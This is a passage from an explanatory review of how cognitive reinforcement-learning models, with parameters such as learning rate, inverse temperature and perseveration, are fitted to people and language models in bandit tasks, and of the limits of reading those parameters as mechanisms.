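Guiomar and colleagues can therefore calculate two losses. The inference loss is the difference between the agent's success rate and the rate it would have had if it had applied Bayes' rule to the evidence it collected. The sampling loss is the difference between this Bayesian success rate and that of a nearly optimal agent that also chose which buttons to press.

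In a live competition, 46 people finished 100 games each. More than 20 language models each played at least 1,400 games with matching instructions. One difference was that people clicked on a screen that prevented invalid choices, while language models sometimes picked an unavailable button or gave no valid answer.

People named the right button in about 61% of games, as did the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The top quarter of people did about seven percentage points better. Across language models, overall success had a correlation of −0.99 with inference loss and −0.47 with sampling loss. Extended reasoning mostly reduced the inference loss, and some models then used their evidence better than people did. Extended reasoning improved the choice of buttons only slightly, and the best people remained well ahead.

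Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a four-parameter model to people and language models. The fits indicate that reasoning makes language models more like people in how they accumulate evidence and turn it into a choice, but that the models still gather evidence differently from people. The paper uses β for memory and κ for sampling strategy, so these values are not comparable with an inverse temperature or a perseveration parameter.

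*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) gave language models separate tasks for exploring and for exploiting. Reasoning models were most promising at exploiting what was already known, although they were still too slow or expensive for many practical uses. These results agree with those of Guiomar and colleagues. The study measures performance and does not fit a cognitive model, so the agreement does not depend on either study's choice of parameters.

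The four-option results of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern, since reasoning greatly improved the scores while φ stayed negative. Their two-option results do not, because there reasoning made most language models seek uncertain options at least as much as people do. Choosing what to try next is easier with two options and constant payoffs. With four options and drifting payoffs, or with buttons that appear and disappear, an agent has to keep track of what it has not checked recently, and language models may be worse at this than people.

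### Which language models the results cover

All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments between March and August 2025, using a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini among other models. Their newest model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guiomar and colleagues included GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Sohail and colleagues included GPT-5. The evidence that reasoning leaves φ negative in the four-option task therefore comes from older models than the evidence about gathering and using information.

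The same name can also refer to different systems over time. By the time Zhang and colleagues ran additional experiments in early 2026, with 300-round games and different settings for the randomness of the output, DeepSeek had replaced the version of V3 used in the main experiments with V3.2, so they compare results only within each experiment. A human sample from 2018 is still a reasonable guide to how people play a bandit task, but the parameters of a language model describe one version, which the provider may stop offering within a year.

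## What a parameter estimate does and does not show

A fitted β or φ would not show how a language model arrives at its choices, even if the provider never changed the model. With an algorithm, a researcher can read the rule and check the estimates against it.

### Fits to agents with a known rule

Zhang and colleagues fitted their softmax model with β, φ and κ to three standard bandit algorithms, none of which follows that model. UCB adds a bonus for options it has chosen less often and never chooses at random. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from that option's current probability distribution, and the draws vary more for options whose values are more uncertain. ε-greedy does not use uncertainty. The table gives the group means.

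| Algorithm | β, two options | φ, two options | β, four options | φ, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.683 | 1.40 | 0.057 | −9.98 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.224 | −1.84 | 0.029 | −13.18 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.152 | −5.63 | 0.042 | −7.77 |

UCB's φ changes sign between the tasks, probably because the algorithm does not account for drift. Thompson sampling is more likely to try a low-valued option when that option's value is more uncertain, yet its φ is negative in both tasks. A second set of results in the same appendix gives ε-greedy a φ of −0.84 in the four-option task instead of −7.77, so the two fits probably used different data or settings.

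The earlier ε-greedy example showed that φ can change a lot because it is a ratio. Those fits, to a two-option task with 300 rounds, also included ε = 0, which always picks the option with the best average so far and does not explore. But its φ was 3.25, with a posterior standard deviation of only 0.09.

The large uncertainty bonus probably comes from the opening of each game, when Zhang and colleagues made every algorithm try each option once before its rule took over. In round 2, the option already tried has an uncertainty S of 3 and the other has 10. With β = 0.70, a φ of 3.25 raises the log odds of the untried option by 16, enough for the model to predict that choice almost with certainty. If the fit included those rounds, the bonus describes a choice the researchers imposed. The narrow posterior means only that the choices determine φ well within this model.

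β did better, falling at every step as ε rose, from 0.703 to 0.012. Within one algorithm and one task, then, β correctly ranked the versions by how randomly they chose. However, it also fell steadily when Zhang and colleagues raised the size of UCB's bonus, and UCB has no random step. Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, explain why this can happen. β also absorbs whatever the rest of the model cannot explain, as it did when the simpler models left out φ, so a low β can reflect chance or a missing rule.

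The estimates of κ have a similar problem. No algorithm here is more likely to choose an option because it chose it before, but at ε = 0.1 the weight on repetition, βκ, was 1.06, which nearly triples the odds of repeating. ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average even when its lead is tiny, whereas a softmax gives close options nearly even odds. The fitted model therefore uses the repetition term to account for ε-greedy repeatedly choosing an option with a small lead.

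These fits support using the parameters, especially β, to compare choices within one task and one model. They also show that the sign of φ cannot be taken as evidence that the agent contains an uncertainty bonus, nor the size of κ as evidence that it contains a habit.

### An inverse temperature at its upper limit

Wang and colleagues' study shows how much a conclusion can depend on a limit. They had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, for 100 rounds per run. In one condition both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, and in the other X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. The prompt listed all earlier choices and outcomes, and the model answered with a single letter.

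With the most deterministic settings and equal payoffs, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, the model chose one planet at least 80% of the time. People in a comparable experiment split their choices about evenly.

Wang and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model with the delta rule and softmax, limiting β to between 0 and 5. With equal payoffs, the group estimates of β lay between 4.9984 and 4.9991, and those of α between 0.09 and 0.22. The prior on the median β was uniform from 0 to 5, so it gave a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to a value that close to the limit. The data therefore drove the estimates of β to the upper limit.

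Wang and colleagues conclude from the estimates that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so an early lucky win determines the choice for the rest of the run. They state that the values near 5 reflect real determinism and not a distortion caused by the limit.

At β = 5, choices in this task are far from deterministic. The value of a planet that pays 1 a quarter of the time settles around 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is 0, the lowest possible, the chance of staying is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.25)), or 0.78. Fluctuations in the value do not raise the average chance of staying, because the softmax curve flattens as the difference grows. After a loss the value is lower, and with the fitted learning rates the model predicts a switch at least 24% of the time.

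Long streaks of identical choices show the mismatch more clearly. An agent with β = 5 would make 50 identical choices in a row in fewer than one run in a thousand, but in about two-thirds of their runs, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 chose the same planet every time after the opening rounds. Simulating choices from the fitted model would reveal this mismatch.

Half of the paper's interpretation could still hold if the limit on β were removed. An agent with a very large β picks at random until one planet pays, then stays with it, because that planet's value remains above 0 while the other's is still 0. On average it would lose three times before its first win and switch after half of those losses, which is about 2% of the losses in the whole run. If it started with X, as the language models almost always did, it would settle on X in about 62% of runs when payoffs were equal and 94% when X was better.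 Gemini-2.5 chose X in 61% and 98% of rounds, respectively, and DeepSeek in about 50% and 95%.

The conclusion about slow learning would not hold. An agent that stays with the first planet to give a reward behaves the same way whether α is 0.1 or 0.8, so its choices contain almost no information about the learning rate. The low estimates of α probably depend on the limit on β. When β cannot go higher, this model can predict staying only with a low α, which keeps the planet's value from dropping much after a loss.

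Perseveration is the main rival explanation. A constant κ of 3.5 makes an agent repeat its last choice 97% of the time, whatever the outcome. It would spread its few switches over the whole run, and only about 6% of its runs would have no switches in 90 rounds, which is far too few to fit the data. A choice kernel, in which a habit grows with every repetition, fits better because it makes the agent switch easily at first and hardly ever later.

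The average rate of switching after losses cannot distinguish a growing habit from a very large β, but the rounds before the first win can. Neither planet has any value yet, so an agent guided by value switches half the time, while one guided by habit stays more and more often.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their closing section and suggest adding perseveration, lapses or uncertainty to the model to find out whether the values at the limit reflect determinism or a misspecified model. The estimates show that the language models were far more consistent than the fitted model could represent, but they don't show why.

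People can also lock in early. *The road not taken* describes earlier experiments in which people chose between two identical options after seeing one of them more often. When both paid 75% of the time, people tended to settle early, and their mistaken first impression lasted. When both paid 25% of the time, they sampled fairly evenly and corrected it. The language models differ from people most clearly when staying with an option brings little reward.

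### β is not the decoding temperature

A language model also has a temperature setting, and it is easy to confuse the two. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the program picks token j with probability

P(j) ∝ exp(score_j / T)

Here T is the decoding temperature. The formula has the same form as the softmax in a cognitive model, but it applies to the language model's internal scores, whereas β multiplies values that the researcher calculates from the rewards. T and β would have a simple relationship only if the difference between the scores for X and Y were always proportional to the difference in Q, in which case doubling T would halve β.

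The effect of T also depends on how far apart the scores are. When one answer scores far above the others, a model's choices stay consistent at any ordinary temperature. If X leads by 1, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of X from 73% to 62%. If X leads by 10, the same change lowers it from 99.995% to 99.3%, which is hard to detect in 100 rounds.

Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 and also varied top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When the answer is a single letter, the most probable token usually has at least half of the probability, so with a top-p of 0.5 it is the only token that can be sampled. Their setting with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.5 was therefore nearly as deterministic as a temperature of 0.

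Across the four settings, β stayed near its limit with one exception. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5 had a β of about 0.93 in the condition where X was better, switched after 51% of losses, and earned 50 rewards per run instead of 74. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in rewards to invalid answers, which made up around 2% of answers. Losing two rounds in a hundred can explain only a small part of a drop of 24 rewards, so the high temperature probably made the choices more random. In the other cases, the limit could have hidden a change in β, since a fall from 30 to 15 would look the same as no change.

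Zhang and colleagues had no such low limit. They ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at low, default and high temperatures in both of their tasks and found no systematic shift in β, φ or κ. The differences between settings were small and well within the uncertainty of the estimates. This supports their conclusion that the effect of reasoning on the estimates does not come from random token sampling.

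A low β does not imply that an agent is unpredictable, because even a completely deterministic agent can have an estimated β near 0. Suppose a language model at a temperature of 0 always alternates between X and Y. Its choices do not follow the rewards, so the delta rule with softmax can do no better than β = 0 and a probability of 50% for every choice. Adding a perseveration parameter κ of −5 raises the probability of the same record to more than 99% per choice.

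Choosing unpredictably can also be a good strategy. In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) rewarded mice for sequences of choices that did not repeat. With training, the mice came to choose almost at random, which brought them a high rate of reward, though learning the best sequence would have brought more. In such a task, a low β might look like carelessness or weak interest in the reward, even though the mice had adapted to what the experimenters rewarded.

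### Habits that look like biased learning

The earlier example of an agent with α = 0.3, β = 3 and κ = 0.9 shows why leaving out κ can make a habit look like biased learning. Starting from equal values of 0.5, that agent repeats its choice 61% of the time after a loss. A model without κ cannot predict more than 50% in this situation, because a loss cannot raise the value of the chosen option. It comes closest to 61% when its learning rate for losses is near 0. If the learning rate for gains stays high, the agent looks optimistic, as if it learns from gains and ignores losses.

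*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) used simulated agents to test how leaving a feature out of the fitted model affects the parameter estimates. Agents with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices appeared to learn more from gains than from losses when the model left out the habit. Agents with unequal learning rates and no habit appeared to repeat choices out of habit when the model had a single learning rate. A model with both the habit and separate learning rates recovered the true parameters in both cases.

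They then ran an online experiment in which 143 people saw only the outcome of the option they chose. A model without perseveration estimated faster learning from gains than from losses. This difference disappeared when the model included a perseveration term that covered several past choices. A term for the last choice alone reduced the difference but did not remove it, so the κ in many bandit models, including that of Zhang and colleagues, may be too simple to keep perseveration from biasing the learning-rate estimates.

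*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, by Palminteri and colleagues, provided the well-known evidence for optimistic learning. They reasoned that people with a stronger bias should come to prefer one of two options even when both are rewarded equally often. A habit of repeating past choices also produces such preferences. Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed the data, which came from 20 people in each of two versions of the task. When people saw only the outcome of their own choice, the bias vanished once the model included gradual perseveration, a tendency to repeat choices that builds up over trials. When they also saw the outcome of the other option, a weaker form of the bias remained.

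In another data set, 16 people studied by Niv and colleagues showed the opposite bias, learning faster from losses. The bias stayed the same when Sugawara and Katahira added perseveration to the model, and their estimate of perseveration was close to 0. The task included rounds in which people had no choice, which may have prevented a habit from forming. Biased learning therefore probably does occur, but researchers can't tell unless they also fit perseveration.

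### Errors in learning that look like exploration

The delta rule assumes that the agent calculates each update exactly, so any choice of the lower-valued option counts as randomness in choosing. People may also make errors in the update itself. Findling, Skvortsova and colleagues, in *Computational noise in reward-guided learning drives behavioral variability in volatile environments*, argue that such errors account for much of the variability in people's choices. The model they use adds a random error to every update:

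Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + error

Noise in choices and noise in value updates produce different patterns of behaviour. Suppose an agent values option A at 0.6 and option B at 0.5. If its choices are noisy, it occasionally picks B and is likely to return to A in the next round. If a noisy update lowers its estimate of A to 0.4, it favours B for several rounds, until new rewards correct the estimate. A model whose only noise is in the softmax would fit both patterns by lowering β, and a researcher might describe both as exploration.

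*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* estimated noise in learning separately from noise in choice. In the condition with more volatile payoffs, people chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other two conditions. A single β would have combined these opposite changes.

This distinction is harder to test in language models. A model that reads the full list of rewards in every round can miscalculate an average in one round and get it right in the next, so its errors need not persist. The fitted β would then partly reflect arithmetic mistakes, and better arithmetic would look like less exploration. This may be part of why reasoning raised β in the two-option task of Zhang and colleagues.

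### Working memory that looks like a high learning rate

People can also remember the last few outcomes without averaging them into a value. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets with 594 people to separate remembering from averaging. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. Working memory holds only a few items, so it should help much more with two pictures than with six. A delta rule updates each picture's values separately, so it predicts no such difference.

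People learned almost perfectly with two pictures but only gradually with six. Fitting a model without working memory would give a high α for the fast learning. The same confusion has affected a clinical conclusion about schizophrenia, where an apparent learning deficit in patients came entirely from working memory, according to *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age*.

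Collins expected a slower reward-learning process to take over as working memory became overloaded, but the errors did not fit this. With six pictures, people who made a mistake were about as likely to repeat an earlier mistake as to make a new one, so they were not learning from their errors. The best model combined working memory with a habit process that makes people more likely to repeat whatever they did before, rewarded or not.

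The habit cannot learn to find rewards by itself. In Collins's simulations of a two-option bandit, an agent with only the habit performed at chance. When working memory guided some of the choices towards the better option, the habit came to favour that option too, and the agent behaved similarly to one using the delta rule. The same result held in a version of the picture task with uncertain rewards, but only 34 people took part.

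*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used programs generated by AI to model human choices in a bandit task with four options. In the best program, the update for the chosen option could be reduced to replacing the old value with the latest reward, which corresponds to α = 1, while the values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards. The last reward therefore encouraged people to repeat a choice and earlier rewards encouraged them to switch, a pattern that no value of α in the basic model produces.

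### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate describes a person, it should carry over from one task to another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30 who did three learning tasks in one session. The best-fitting model for each task gave the following average learning rates.

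| Task | α after good outcomes | α after bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Match four butterflies with two flowers; the right answer pays 70% of the time | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| Find the box with a coin; the right box pays 75% of the time and changes without warning | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Find the right button for each of two to five pictures; feedback is always accurate | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The learning rates differed more between tasks than between people. Some of this reflects sensible adaptation, since a box that can change at any time calls for fast updating. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found similar adaptation within a single task, where people's fitted learning rates were higher in blocks with more changeable payoffs. The picture task differs for another reason. Its model includes working memory, which accounts for most of the fast learning, so α measures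 only the slower learning that remains.

The averages did not carry over between tasks, and people's rankings did so only partly. For learning from good outcomes and for noise in choice, people's estimates in the butterfly task predicted their estimates in each of the other two tasks, but the estimates in those two did not predict each other. For learning from bad outcomes, the relationship was slightly negative. A bad outcome in the picture task always meant that the answer was wrong, so learning quickly from it helped, whereas in the box task it could be bad luck, and people who learned more slowly from it did better.

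Poor estimates could also cause such weak relationships. To check this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated agents that kept the same parameters in all three tasks and fitted them in the same way. The simulated agents' parameters correlated well across tasks, and people's correlations were significantly lower for most parameters and pairs of tasks. Imprecise estimation therefore explains only part of the result. An α of 0.3 in one bandit study and 0.6 in another does not show that the second group learns faster. The same caution applies to comparing a language model with published human values from a different task.

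### Three ways to read the parameters

Many researchers treat parameters as measurements of a mechanism in which the agent stores a value, updates it by a fraction α of the prediction error and chooses with a randomness set by β. The main support for this view comes from neuroscience, where the prediction errors of the delta rule match aspects of dopamine signals and of activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Wang and colleagues interpret their fits to language models similarly, writing that the fit "revealed the underlying strategies".

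A model with the wrong mechanism can still fit well. Fitting the softmax model gave precise parameter estimates for algorithms that do not contain those parameters, and Collins showed that a habit and a short memory together can be mistaken for the delta rule. A good fit, even combined with good parameter recovery, does not rule out these alternatives, because recovery is tested on simulated agents that follow the model.

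Zhang and colleagues more modestly describe their fit as a projection of an agent's choices onto a set of interpretable parameters, without assuming that the agent works like the model. This avoids the objection from the algorithms, since a projection only has to describe what the agent did. A fitted model also takes each agent's own rewards into account, unlike simpler statistics such as the share of switches after a loss, which depends on which rewards the agent happened to receive.

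A summary is less useful, however, if it changes with the choice of task or model. UCB's φ changed sign between tasks, and adding φ and κ to the model reversed the ranking of people and language models on β. Calling these numbers a projection does not settle which projection to use. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second kind of model, which estimates how quickly an agent reduces its random exploration. By that measure o3-mini explored too little, although it had a higher φ than people in the ten-round two-option games. An agent that seeks information early and then stops could produce both results, but a reader who saw only one would get a different impression of o3-mini.

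Some critics object to fitting cognitive models to language models, because language models have little in common with the brain and choose their words partly by random sampling. Wang and colleagues reply first that theories have often been useful before anyone understood the underlying mechanism, as in Boltzmann's statistical physics. They add that people increasingly think with the help of language models, so the tendencies of these systems become part of human decisions. The first reply justifies fitting cognitive models provisionally. The second is a good reason to study the choices of language models, but it does not show that α and β are the right way to describe those choices.

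The prompts in both studies listed the whole history, so the language model could have worked out each answer from the list without carrying a value from one round to the next. A fitted α would then describe how much weight the model gives old entries, and nothing in the system would correspond to an update.

This objection also applies to people if they rely on remembered outcomes. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question the same assumption, that a few gradually updated values both summarise past rewards and drive choices. They replaced parts of a cognitive model with neural networks to find out which parts were needed to explain the data. Whether an agent has a brain matters less here than whether something inside it performs the function that the model assigns to Q, which researchers can test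 in both people and language models.

### Evidence for a mechanism

Interventions can test whether a parameter corresponds to a separate process, because a change to that process should affect this parameter but not the others. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* applied this test in people. The researchers first fitted models to sessions with sham stimulation, separating a bias in responding, a bias in learning and a tendency to persist. They then stimulated two brain regions with ultrasound and concluded that the regions have distinct roles in learning.

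A researcher can edit a language model's record of the past, which is impossible with people. In the two-planet task, the researcher could keep the list of choices and move the wins from X to Y. The model should then choose Y if its choices depend on value, or stay with X if they depend on a habit of repeating. This would separate the two explanations, which the average switching rates could not distinguish.

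Predicting behaviour in a new task is also a stronger test than fitting the old one. Wang and colleagues estimate α = 0.2 and β = 5. If these estimates are right and planet X, which had given a reward 75% of the time, stops giving rewards, the model predicts that the agent will leave X about 40% of the time after ten unrewarded visits. With a growing habit or a very large β, the agent would almost always stay. A researcher could write down this prediction before running any new rounds.

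Jepma and colleagues asked 35 adults and 25 adolescents aged 12 to 15 to estimate the average of a series of numbers, updating the estimate after each one. In this task, the learning rate can be calculated without fitting a model, by dividing the change in the estimate by the prediction error. Adolescents had higher learning rates, and in the Kalman filter, a belief that the average was changing explained this difference. That belief, estimated from the first task, statistically accounted for differences in exploration between the age groups in a separate two-option task. However, choices in the second task gave no evidence that people were updating their expectations in the way the filter describes.

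Response times help separate reward learning from working memory, because fitting both speed and choice constrains a model more than fitting choice alone. Brain signals can also help distinguish between models, although a signal that follows the delta rule's prediction error may also follow quantities in a rival model.

When a language model's weights are available, researchers can look for a pattern of internal activity that rises and falls with Q, then change that pattern and see whether the choices shift by the amount β implies. Finding such a pattern without changing it would be weak evidence that the model uses a value at all, because the last reward and the number of wins so far also rise and fall with Q.
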